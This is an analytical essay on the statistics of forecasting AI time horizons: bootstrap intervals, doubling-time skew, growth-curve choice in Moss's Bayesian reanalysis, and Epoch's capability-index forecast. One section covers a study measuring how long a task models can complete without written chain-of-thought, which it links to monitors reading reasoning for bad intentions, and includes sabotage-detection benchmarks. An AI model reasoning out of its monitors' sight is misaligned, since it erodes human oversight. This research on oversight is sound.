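The first step differs from how METR calculates its published intervals for individual horizons. METR (2026) redraws the tasks independently for each AI model, so a forecaster who samples from those intervals misses the errors that the AI models share. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a study of when AI models should stop reasoning, applies each redraw of the questions to all six of its AI models and solves its optimisation problems again each time. It also states that the AI models and benchmarks stay fixed, so its intervals do not extend to other AI model families.

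Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied the correlation between automatic and human scores for systems that summarise documents. They calculated 95% intervals from half of the systems and documents by redrawing the documents, the systems or both, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation in the other half. Across three datasets, the intervals contained it 58 to 70% of the time when the researchers redrew only documents, 76 to 81% when they redrew only systems, and 82 to 98% when they redrew both. Redrawing both came closest to 95%, though even a correct interval could contain the correlation less often than that, because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error.

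Adding more tasks mainly reduces the uncertainty from sampling tasks, and the same is true of models. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), using more documents narrowed the intervals by 12% and 14% on two datasets when both systems and documents were resampled, but by 1% and 6% when only systems were.

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap for crossed data is exact. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that redrawing rows and columns independently usually makes the variance slightly too large. The method counts the noise specific to one AI model on one task about three times, once through the AI models, once through the tasks and once through their combination. This noise is a small part of the total in an average over a large table.

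It can matter more for a trend line, where much of the shared error does not affect the slope. If nearly all the scatter about METR's line were noise of this kind, the standard error of the slope could be up to √3 (about 1.7) times too large. A forecaster should therefore also report the separate task and model bootstraps, to show how much each contributes.

### When the first AI model crosses

All these intervals are for the date when the trend line reaches the threshold. The first AI model to reach the threshold can do so earlier, if it is above the line, or later, because models come out only on particular dates.

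Both effects depend on how often developers release AI models. Suppose the line doubles every 129 days and individual models scatter about it independently by 0.5 doublings. If developers release a model every 20 days, the first one to exceed the threshold arrives on average about five weeks before the line crosses it, because many models have a chance to be unusually good. If they release one every 60 days, the first arrives on average about two weeks after the line crosses, because fewer models have that chance and the gaps between releases are longer.

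Forecasting this date requires another step in each redraw. After fitting the line, the forecaster generates a schedule of future releases, gives each future AI model a random deviation from the line, and records the release date of the first one above the threshold. The result depends on an assumed release schedule, which the bootstrap of past AI models does not provide.

METR's measurements include an example of each kind. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12.0 hours, was the first model in the seven-model series above 8 hours. It came out in February 2026, about when Malo and colleagues' line from 2023 reached that level. The same line reached 16 hours around late June, but METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours in April. The interval for that measurement includes values well below 16, so the model's true horizon may not have passed 16 hours. A measurement that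 is too high is more likely to produce a first crossing than one that is too low, so the first recorded crossing tends to come too early.

Gaps in testing have the opposite effect. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable AI models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Developers also have unreleased models. Metavert reports that METR put the public frontier between mid-February and mid-March 2026 at about 12 hours, but judged that companies' internal models were probably already at 16 hours or more.

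## Time horizons without written reasoning: a very wide doubling-time interval

AI models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. People who monitor AI models read these steps for signs of bad intentions. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning. The time horizon is still the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%, but the model has to answer immediately.

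These horizons are much shorter than METR's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up that tests a newer OpenAI model on the same tasks, quotes the paper's figure for GPT-5.5 as 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes.

*Think Fast* finds that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days and an R² of 0.84. The upper bound is 4.1 times the lower bound, compared with 1.4 times for Kwa and colleagues' trend since 2019.

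### The tasks

The follow-up uses 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* suite. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token, a short piece of text that an AI model produces in one pass through its network, so the model can't reason in writing before it answers. The other six require longer answers, such as a computer program. The subjects include arithmetic, school exams, chess puzzles and spotting sabotage by other AI systems.

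GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles but 2.6 hours on one of the sabotage benchmarks. Sixteen benchmarks give usable separate estimates, with a median of two to three minutes. A single horizon for the whole suite therefore depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks.

The result also depends on what counts as no reasoning. When the testers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens let it do more computation before answering.

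### Estimated solve times as a source of noise

Each horizon comes from a curve that relates success to the time a task takes humans, and *Think Fast* relies on estimates of that time, which can be rough. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), for example, the times for a 15-question mathematics contest come from its three-hour limit and an assumption that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. METR warns there that the estimated trend is fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

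Researchers can also ask AI models to estimate the times. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a full task description and some reference points, and asks for one number in minutes, without an error bar.

An ordinary task bootstrap resamples the questions but treats their solve times as exact. *Think Fast* adds a separate layer for error in those times. A bootstrap of this kind multiplies the estimated times in each resample by random factors about as large as the likely errors, and uses the same altered times for all the AI models.

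The effect depends on how widely the errors are shared. METR estimates that the noise in its own expert-estimated times has a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings. Independent errors of that size would almost cancel out across thousands of questions. If the questions within each benchmark shared one error, averaging over 31 equally weighted benchmarks would still leave a standard deviation of about 0.27 doublings. One error shared by the whole suite would not affect the doubling time.

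An error that depends on task length changes the doubling time. Suppose the time estimates are too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, so that the true times are spread twice as widely on a log scale. Any two horizons are then separated by twice as many doublings as estimated, and the true doubling time is half the estimate.

*Think Fast* gets a doubling time of 368 days, with an interval of 169 to 720 days, when it uses a different statistical model of the noise. The central estimate changes by five days and the interval widens by about 5%, so the exact form of the noise matters little. But both versions start from the same estimated times, so their agreement is not evidence that those estimates are free of a consistent error.

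### AI models too weak to measure

GPT-2 and GPT-3 have horizons near or below the shortest times the tasks can measure. A curve fitted to an AI model that fails almost everything can put the 50% point at a tiny fraction of a second, which means little as a human task length. The analyst therefore has to set a floor on the horizon. In *Think Fast*, the doubling time depends on the chosen floor when GPT-2 and GPT-3 are included in the fit, but is stable without them.

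An invented series shows why. Six AI models come out in years 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The last four have horizons of 22.5, 45, 90 and 180 seconds, which double exactly once a year. The first two are too weak to measure, so the analyst gives both the floor value.

| Floor for the first two AI models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 211 days | 0.96 |
| 1 second | 316 days | 0.98 |
| 5 seconds | 481 days | 0.97 |
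| First two left out | 365 days | 1.00 |

A lower floor makes the line steeper because it pulls down both early points, which influence the slope most. Leaving them out removes the problem but shortens the series, which would make the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large if the scatter about the line stayed the same.

Better short tasks would help more. Kwa and colleagues wrote short tasks, most of which take people 2 to 15 seconds, to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. They built a separate web app to time people because their usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement.

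Even so, these early values are hard to update. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the testing software. Instead, it used their old horizons in the long trend. Time horizons double every 196.5 days in that trend, compared with every 130.8 days in the trend since 2023. Some of that difference may be a real speed-up, but the size of the difference depends on the three old values.

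Environmental scientists have the same difficulty with pollutants too dilute for their instruments to detect. They often replace each missing value with half the detection limit. *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach* illustrates how such substitutions can bias a trend and raise the risk of detecting one that does not exist. In a small simulation study, *Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits* found that using half the limit could cause bias unless only 5 to 10% of the values were below the detection limit, and in the invented series a third of the values are.

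The study recommends censored regression, the method described earlier for horizons above 16 hours. For an early AI model, the fit would use only the fact that its horizon is below the limit. With a limit of five seconds, the fit recovers the one-year doubling time, because the line through the four later AI models is already below five seconds at both early dates.

### AI models too strong to measure

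GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Its success rate no longer falls clearly as tasks take humans longer, so the fitted curve is very shallow. On the 31 single-token benchmarks, the follow-up's estimate of the horizon is 2.5 hours without resampling, but the bootstrap median is 7.2 hours and the interval has no meaningful upper limit. The testers discarded the 6.6% of bootstrap samples in which the curve was too flat to give a horizon.

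To get a more useful number, they added hypothetical benchmarks with human times of two hours or more and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The result depends on how many they added:

| Hypothetical benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 h | 13 min to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 h | 9.3 min to 219 h |
| 3 | 39 min | 9.4 min to 4.9 h |
| 10 | 21 min | 7.7 to 57 min |
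| 20 | 16 min | 6.8 to 37 min |

The follow-up estimates the horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. It defends the zeros by citing Astra's low scores on some puzzles that take people much less time, such as 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen. A reader objected that Astra might well pass half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the upper limit of one hour comes from assuming it would fail them all. The objection seems right about the upper limit. The lower limit depends less on that assumption, since it stays between about 7 and 13 minutes in every row.

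Going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 15 or 40 minutes takes 2.3 or 3.7 doublings. At 373 days each, that is 2.4 or 3.8 years of progress between two models released less than a year apart. The follow-up says this would be a significant increase in the rate of progress. But GPT-5.5's interval reaches 62 minutes, so the two measurements are too imprecise to show how large the jump was.

### From the interval to a date

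Suppose a threshold is ten doublings above GPT-5.5's time horizon of 3 minutes. That is about 51 hours, a little over a working week. Reaching it would take 10.2 years at 373 days per doubling, or 4.6 and 18.9 years at the ends of the doubling-time interval. Counting from June 2026, the crossing date is in the second half of 2036, with a range from the start of 2031 to spring 2045.

Even this range includes only the error in the doubling time. At the central pace, the wait would be 1.9 years longer if GPT-5.5's true horizon were 0.84 minutes, and 4.5 years shorter if it were 62 minutes. Errors in the starting horizon matter more here than in METR's trend, because each doubling takes longer and the upper limit for GPT-5.5 is about 20 times its estimate.

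### The long side changes ends

The interval for the doubling time extends 206 days below the estimate and 318 days above it, so it is wider on the side of slower growth. Converted to doublings per year, the interval is 0.53 to 2.19, with a central estimate of 0.98. It is now wider on the side of faster growth, extending 1.21 above the estimate and 0.45 below it.

Taking the reciprocal of the growth rate to get the doubling time reverses the order of the bootstrap results and changes the distances between them, though the evidence is the same. When growth is slow, a small change in the rate changes the doubling time a lot. Going from 0.53 to 0.98 doublings a year shortens the doubling time by 318 days, while going from 0.98 to 2.19 shortens it by only 206.

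A doubling time of 167 to 691 days is equivalent to 0.53 to 2.19 doublings a year, but readers will probably notice the risk of a long delay in the first range and the chance of very fast progress in the second. The data allow both, and which matters more depends on whether the question fixes a threshold or a date. The wait for a fixed threshold is proportional to the doubling time, so the range of crossing dates extends furthest on the late side. If the date is fixed instead, the number of doublings is proportional to the rate, and four years of growth from 3 minutes gives 13 minutes at the slow end, 45 minutes at the centre and 21.5 hours at the fast end.

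The difference between two trends can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in doubling time or doublings a year. METR gives the pace of Tesla's self-driving software as 0.6 doublings a year in one place and as a doubling time of about 20 months in another, which are the same speed. Time horizons on METR's software and reasoning benchmarks double every two to six months. The gap between doubling times of six and 20 months is 14 months, while the gap between two and six months is only 4. In doublings a year, the first gap is 1.4 and the second is 4, so the second is larger.

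Cancer researchers have long had to choose between growth rates and doubling times. In *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level* (2009), Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues simulated two groups of 100 tumours that grew by an average of 1.02% and 1.38% a day. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 68 and 50 days, but the average doubling times were 66 and 63 days because a few nearly static tumours had extreme values. One tumour that shrank by 0.05% a day had a doubling time of minus 1,412 days. The groups' growth rates differed highly significantly, but their doubling times did not differ significantly (p = 0.4). Mehrara and colleagues reran the simulation until it showed the contrast well, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

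They recommend always using the growth rate. A forecaster can do this when fitting and averaging trends, but converting the result to a date brings the skew back. Fieller's interval for the date is also skewed, and it has no latest date when the slope could be zero.

### What an R² of 0.84 leaves out

R² is the share of the variation in the log horizons that the trend line accounts for. A value of 0.84 means that the line fits the measured horizons fairly well. It does not give the error in the slope, which also depends on the number of AI models, n. For a simple fitted line, the standard error of the slope divided by the slope is

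√((1/R² − 1)/(n − 2))

With 12 AI models and an R² of 0.84, the standard error of the fitted slope is 14% of the slope. After the small-sample correction, the 95% interval for a doubling time of 373 days would be 285 to 539 days. Even if task times were measured perfectly, ten doublings would then take between 7.8 and 14.8 years.

The published interval is wider than that, and errors in solve times can widen it without lowering R². If the true times are spread twice as widely on a log scale as the estimates, correcting them doubles both the spread of the points and the slope of the fitted line. R² stays at 0.84, but the doubling time falls from 373 to about 187 days.

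The floor has a similar effect in the invented series. R² is between 0.96 and 0.98 for all three floors, but ten doublings take 5.8 years with a floor of 0.1 seconds and 13.2 years with a floor of 5 seconds.

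## Moss's reanalysis: several growth curves, one dataset

Kwa and colleagues, Malo and colleagues and *Think Fast* all fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Their intervals allow for errors in the line's slope and level, but not for a curved trend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results for AI models released up to December 2025. All four fit the past about equally well, but their predictions of when the time horizon will reach 125 years range from the end of 2029 to almost certainly never.

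### Estimating ability and difficulty together

METR fits its success curves first and its trend line afterwards. Moss estimates everything at once, using a Bayesian form of item response theory. The logit of the chance that AI model m completes task i is

aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)

where θₘ is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The remaining term, aᵢ, measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. METR's curves have a separate steepness for each AI model, while Moss's steepness belongs to the task.

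A second equation links difficulty to human time:

bᵢ = α + κ ln tᵢ + uᵢ

Here tᵢ is the task's human time, and uᵢ is the extra difficulty or ease specific to that task. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The third equation makes ability a function of release date, plus a random term because AI models released on the same day can differ. Moss tried four functions:

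- **Linear:** ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon doubles at a constant pace.
- **Quadratic:** a term in the square of time allows the doublings to speed up.
- **Power law:** ability depends on time raised to an estimated exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the linear curve, and a higher one gives accelerating growth. The data favoured exponents above 1.
- **Saturating:** ability follows an S-curve towards a ceiling.

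### From posterior draws to dates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior. Moss's software represented each posterior by 4,000 random draws. Each draw is a complete set of plausible values for the abilities, difficulties and growth-curve coefficients.

Each draw gives one crossing date. The ability needed for a 50% chance on an average task of length t* is α + κ ln t*, and the crossing date is when the growth curve reaches that ability. For the linear curve, with level γ₀ and slope γ₁, the date is

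x* = (α + κ ln t* − γ₀)/γ₁

This is the same kind of ratio as in the earlier forecasts. Because each draw contains a level and a slope that are plausible together, the calculation accounts for the correlation between their errors. The middle 95% of the dates form a credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the crossing date if the statistical model and the prior are right.

| Growth curve | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success |
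|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The central dates are means. Moss connects the 125-year threshold with a forecast by the group AI Futures of when AI could automate coding.

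On the linear curve, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That is close to METR's estimate, yet the curve reaches one month a year later than the September 2027 date given by Malo and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a month. Starting from METR's 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months would reach a working month of 167 hours in September 2027 and a calendar month of 720 hours in June 2028. Moss's date fits the calendar month much better. If he used a calendar month, his linear curve reaches a working month around December 2027.

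### Why the data cannot choose a curve

Moss compared the curves using a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a statistical model predicts each result from all the others. Each curve's score is a sum of log probabilities over the whole dataset, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for every curve.

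This kind of test has little power to distinguish between growth curves. An AI model with one result left out still has results on many other tasks, and these determine its estimated ability almost regardless of the curve. A harder test would leave out the newest AI models entirely and predict their results from those of older ones, though it would rely on only a few AI models.

Two simplified curves show how similar different growth trends can look over past data. One rises by a steady 2.75 doublings a year. The other adds 0.3(x² − 1) doublings to that trend, where x is the number of years since September 2024, the average release date in Moss's data. With a suitable starting level, the curves give dates within two months of Moss's linear and quadratic dates, respectively.

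From March 2023 to December 2025, these two curves are never more than 0.4 doublings apart (a factor of 1.3), which is well within METR's usual interval for a single AI model. The gap first reaches one doubling in October 2026, when horizons are already too long for METR's suite to measure well. By September 2028, it is 4.5 doublings (a factor of 23).

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2, might help. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full series best. When Moss added the older results, the curves' scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other, and no smooth curve fit a visible bend in the trend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

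Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, followed up by fitting two straight segments that met in early 2024. The second was more than seven times as steep as the first. When he combined this curve with a single straight line to get the best predictions, the two-segment curve received 64% of the weight. He called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two fit almost equally well.

How well a curve fits past horizons is also a poor guide to how well it will predict future ones. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They caution that the comparison is unfair, because METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, not in the horizon itself. The S-curve grew fastest on 6 June 2025, when the leading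 AI models had horizons of about two hours. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when it grows fastest, so this one implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon exceeded that ceiling in February 2026, even at the lower limit of its interval.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a curve that multiplies separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They offer it as a plausible alternative and do not claim it shows that progress will stall.

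Moss also fitted a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same point from theory. Beyond the simplest growth equations, a process's returns over a finite period cannot show whether it will explode. Growth can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite on any date, as it does on Moss's quadratic curve.

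The prior may matter for the other curves too. AI coding assistants chose Moss's priors, and he did not test how different ones would change the results. He expected little effect because there is a lot of data. That is reasonable for task difficulty, but information about the shape of growth comes from a much smaller number of AI models.

### Uncertainty within and between curves

Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is right. The differences between the rows show how much the date depends on the choice of curve. For one month, the intervals are 14 to 20 months wide and the central dates differ by up to 10 months. For 125 years, the intervals are 28 to 49 months wide and the central dates differ by up to 31 months, even without the saturating curve.

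A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can give each one a probability and mix their draws. Suppose the linear and quadratic curves each get 50%. The variance of the mixed dates is then

average variance within the curves + variance of the curves' means

Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives approximate standard deviations for the one-month date of 3.6 months on the linear curve and 4.9 months on the quadratic one. The average of the two variances is 18 square months. The two mean dates are each five months from their midpoint, which adds another 25 square months. The choice of curve therefore accounts for 58% of the total variance. For the 125-year date it accounts for 73%, because the curves keep moving apart.

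To get an interval, the forecaster pools equal numbers of draws from both curves and sorts the dates. With draws approximated from Moss's published intervals, the mixture has a mean of April 2028 and a 95% interval from about April 2027 to April 2029. Averaging the ends of the two curves' intervals would give September 2027 to January 2029, which is too narrow because it leaves out the distance between the curves.

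Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to combine. The chance of reaching one month by the end of 2027 is about 60% on the quadratic curve and under 1% on the linear one, so it is about 30% for the mixture. That figure depends almost entirely on how much weight the forecaster gives to acceleration.

In most draws from the saturating curve, the ceiling is too low for the curve ever to reach the threshold, so the forecaster has no date to record. If the linear and quadratic curves each get 40% of the draws, the saturating curve gets 20%, and we ignore its rare crossings, then 800 draws in a pool of 4,000 count as "never".

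The 800 draws that never cross belong at the end of the sorted list, after every date. Placing them there moves the median from about May to July 2028. The upper end of the 95% interval becomes "never", since more than 2.5% of the draws have no date. The mean is undefined because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Dropping the 800 draws would restore the mean of April 2028, but only as the expected date if a crossing happens. A clearer forecast would state an 80% chance of ever crossing and give the median date separately.

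All four curves also assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and mixing the curves cannot test this. METR's longest task takes 30 hours. A calendar month is 4.6 doublings beyond that, and 125 years is about 15. *BRIDGE* also finds a linear relation, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason for longer tasks to follow it. All the dates are too late if difficulty rises more slowly beyond 30 hours, and too early if it rises faster.

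### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

Moss also calculated dates for 80% success, which can mean two things when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model's average success rate across all tasks of that length is 80%. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone giving the model a task without knowing how hard it will be.

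Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its success curve has a steepness of 1. At every length, a third of the tasks are of average difficulty, a third are 2 logits easier, and a third are 2 logits harder.

| Task length | Easier tasks | Average tasks | Harder tasks | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 h | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 7.1 h | 91% | 58% | 16% | 55% |
| 2.5 h | 97% | 80% | 35% | 71% |
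| 73 min | 98% | 89% | 53% | 80% |

The typical 80% horizon is 2.5 hours, but the AI model completes only 71% of tasks of that length. Harder tasks lower the average more than easier ones raise it, because success on the easier ones is already close to 100%. The marginal 80% horizon is 73 minutes. At 50% success, the losses and gains cancel, so the typical and marginal horizons are both 10 hours.

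A forecaster has to average the success rates at each length first and then find the length where the average is 80%. If the forecaster instead finds an 80% horizon for each kind of task, the results are 18.5 hours, 2.5 hours and 20 minutes. Their mean is 7.1 hours, but the AI model succeeds only 55% of the time at that length. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon in the correct order, and their statistical model averages over differences between tasks and task families before it solves for the length.

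The gap is far larger in Moss's results than in this example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon is 0.8 minutes. The table shows how this affects the crossing dates for a one-month horizon.

| Growth curve | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2029 (July 2028 to October 2029) | October 2030 (December 2029 to October 2031) | 20 months |
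| Quadratic | February 2028 (May 2027 to February 2029) | January 2029 (December 2027 to August 2030) | 11 months |
| Power law | April 2028 (August 2027 to June 2029) | June 2029 (May 2028 to February 2031) | 14 months |

The change from typical to marginal lowers the horizons of all AI models by about the same factor. A 26-fold reduction equals 4.7 doublings, which means a 20-month delay on the linear curve, at 4.3 months per doubling. The delay is shorter on the two accelerating curves because their doublings are faster by then. Moss says the effect on timelines is no more than about a year, which is roughly right for the accelerating curves but not for the linear one.

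### The exchange with METR

Moss originally argued that METR's 80% horizons were typical horizons, and therefore about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. Kwa disagreed because METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including unusually hard and easy tasks, so its result should be closer to the marginal horizon. METR never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, which it would need to calculate a typical horizon.

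Barry, who had built his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon analysis, agreed with Kwa. A statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties afterwards. METR's model doesn't give each task its own difficulty, so the variation between tasks affects the steepness of the fitted curve instead. In the invented example, a single logistic curve with two-thirds of the original steepness stays within about two percentage points of the mean success rate at every task length below 10 hours and gives the correct marginal horizon of 73 minutes.

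Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's horizons typical. He still doubted that they were marginal, because a marginal horizon seemed to require explicit averaging over task difficulties. Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point, because the marginal horizon depends only on the average success rate at each task length. METR can estimate that rate directly from the results, provided that a logistic curve describes it well.

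The estimates also differ. Kwa read a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes from Moss's charts, for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry's marginal 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's marginal horizon was shorter than METR's.

Barry suspects that the difference comes from tasks whose human times are experts' estimates. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, AI models will do worse on it than on a typical one-hour task. Moss's analysis counts that gap as variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry handles estimated and measured times separately and defines his horizons only for tasks with measured times. Removing noise as large as METR found in expert estimates would reduce Moss's 4.7-fold spread in difficulty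 to about 3.1-fold.

METR's March note on modelling choices also suggests that noise in human times makes its published 80% horizons too short. Barry roughly estimates that correcting for this would lengthen them by about 20%, though he finds it hard to rule out anything from 0 to 50%. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. If Claude Opus 4.5's marginal horizon were 84 minutes, twice METR's figure of 42, instead of 5 minutes, Moss's linear date for one month at 80% success would move from October 2030 to about spring 2029.

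### Human times treated as known

Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because, like METR, he treats each task's human time as exact. He says this could matter a great deal and could also change the horizons themselves. A fuller analysis would estimate the true times along with the other parameters. Moss expects this to bring the typical and marginal horizons closer together, since some of the apparent variation in difficulty would turn out to be error in the human times.

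Korenblit has since built such an analysis from the times of individual human attempts. The errors have a long tail on the slow side, because some people take far longer than others on the same task. A Student's t distribution fit them better than the log-normal or the Weibull distribution that Moss suggested. Korenblit then raised the assumed error in expert estimates by more than half, to match a figure that Barry mentioned, and the results changed little. He did not report new crossing dates, so it is still unclear how much wider Moss's intervals should be.

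## From a capability index to hours: Epoch's forecast for 2028

Moss estimated the abilities of AI models from METR's tasks alone. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimate them from dozens of benchmarks. This lets them compare far more AI models than METR has tested. They extend the trend in ability by three years and convert the result to a time horizon. Their forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

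### From 38 benchmarks to one ability score

A single benchmark separates AI models only within a limited range, because weak ones all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the abilities to the Elo ratings of chess players and the difficulties to the ratings of chess puzzles.

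The formula closely resembles item response theory, but its inputs are average scores on whole benchmarks, not results on individual tasks. This lets the researchers include benchmarks for which only averages are available. It also means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results.

The researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among AI models that set a record at release, ability has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units, or about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

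### From the score to a time horizon

An ability of 4.3 has no obvious practical meaning, so the researchers fitted a second line, between the ability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

One unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, which is 5.3 doublings. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

The researchers fitted this map to a random sample of about 60% of the AI models with both scores and tested it on the rest. It had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a similar map based only on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But a random split tests the map only within the range of existing AI models, and the forecast applies it about 1.65 units above the highest score in the data.

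The forecast did fairly well in its first few months. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the trend and the map together give 8.3 hours for February 2026 and 11.7 hours for April. METR estimated 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both are about 1.5 times the forecast, a gap well within the error of a single METR estimate. However, the trend had risen by less than 0.4 units since GPT-5, so these results are weak evidence about the map at 4.3.

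### What the 95% interval includes

The slope's interval alone is enough to reproduce the published limits. GPT-5's ability is 2.65, so three years of growth at the interval's limits of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year gives abilities of 4.00 and 4.66. The map converts these to 440 and 5,019 hours, or 2.6 and 30 weeks if a week has 168 hours. The published interval therefore seems to leave out any uncertainty in GPT-5's ability and in the map.

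The "weeks" are also 168 hours long, much longer than a 40-hour working week. That is almost exactly METR's working month of 167 hours, so 17 weeks is about 17 months of full-time human work. Reading the forecast as 17 working weeks would underestimate it by a factor of 4.2, or more than eight months of progress on this trend.

The central estimate does not match the limits. Adding 1.65 to an ability of 2.65 gives 4.30, which the map converts to 7.9 weeks. A forecast of 17 weeks requires an ability of about 4.5. The paper gives the 2028 ability as 4.4 in one place and 4.5 in another, perhaps because the fitted trend line is higher than GPT-5's own score. An increase of only 0.2 in ability, from 4.3 to 4.5, doubles the time horizon.

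This mismatch also explains why the interval looks lopsided. The range from 2.6 to 30 weeks covers 3.5 doublings, with 2.7 below 17 weeks and 0.8 above. Measured from 7.9 weeks, the split is more even, with 1.6 doublings below and 1.9 above, so the long lower side is not evidence that slow progress is the larger risk.

Fitting the trend in other reasonable ways can move the forecast outside the interval. When the researchers included AI models from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year and the predicted ability for 2028 fell to about 3.8, which the same map would convert to 1.3 weeks. When they instead allowed the slope to change once, it was 0.69 units a year after April 2024, which gives 37 weeks when projected from GPT-5.

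The choice of benchmarks is a separate source of error. The researchers removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and got slopes between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. That range is about as wide as the published interval for the slope, but its width depends on how many benchmarks they removed each time.

### Errors in the map

In doublings, with h in minutes, the map is

log₂ h = 5.32C − 6.61

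A forecast that uses it has three main errors:

- **The ability trend:** an error in the slope grows with the number of years, and the map multiplies it by 5.32.
- **The fitted map:** an error in the map's own slope grows with the distance from the average ability in the data.
- **Scatter about the map:** two AI models with the same ability can have different time horizons.

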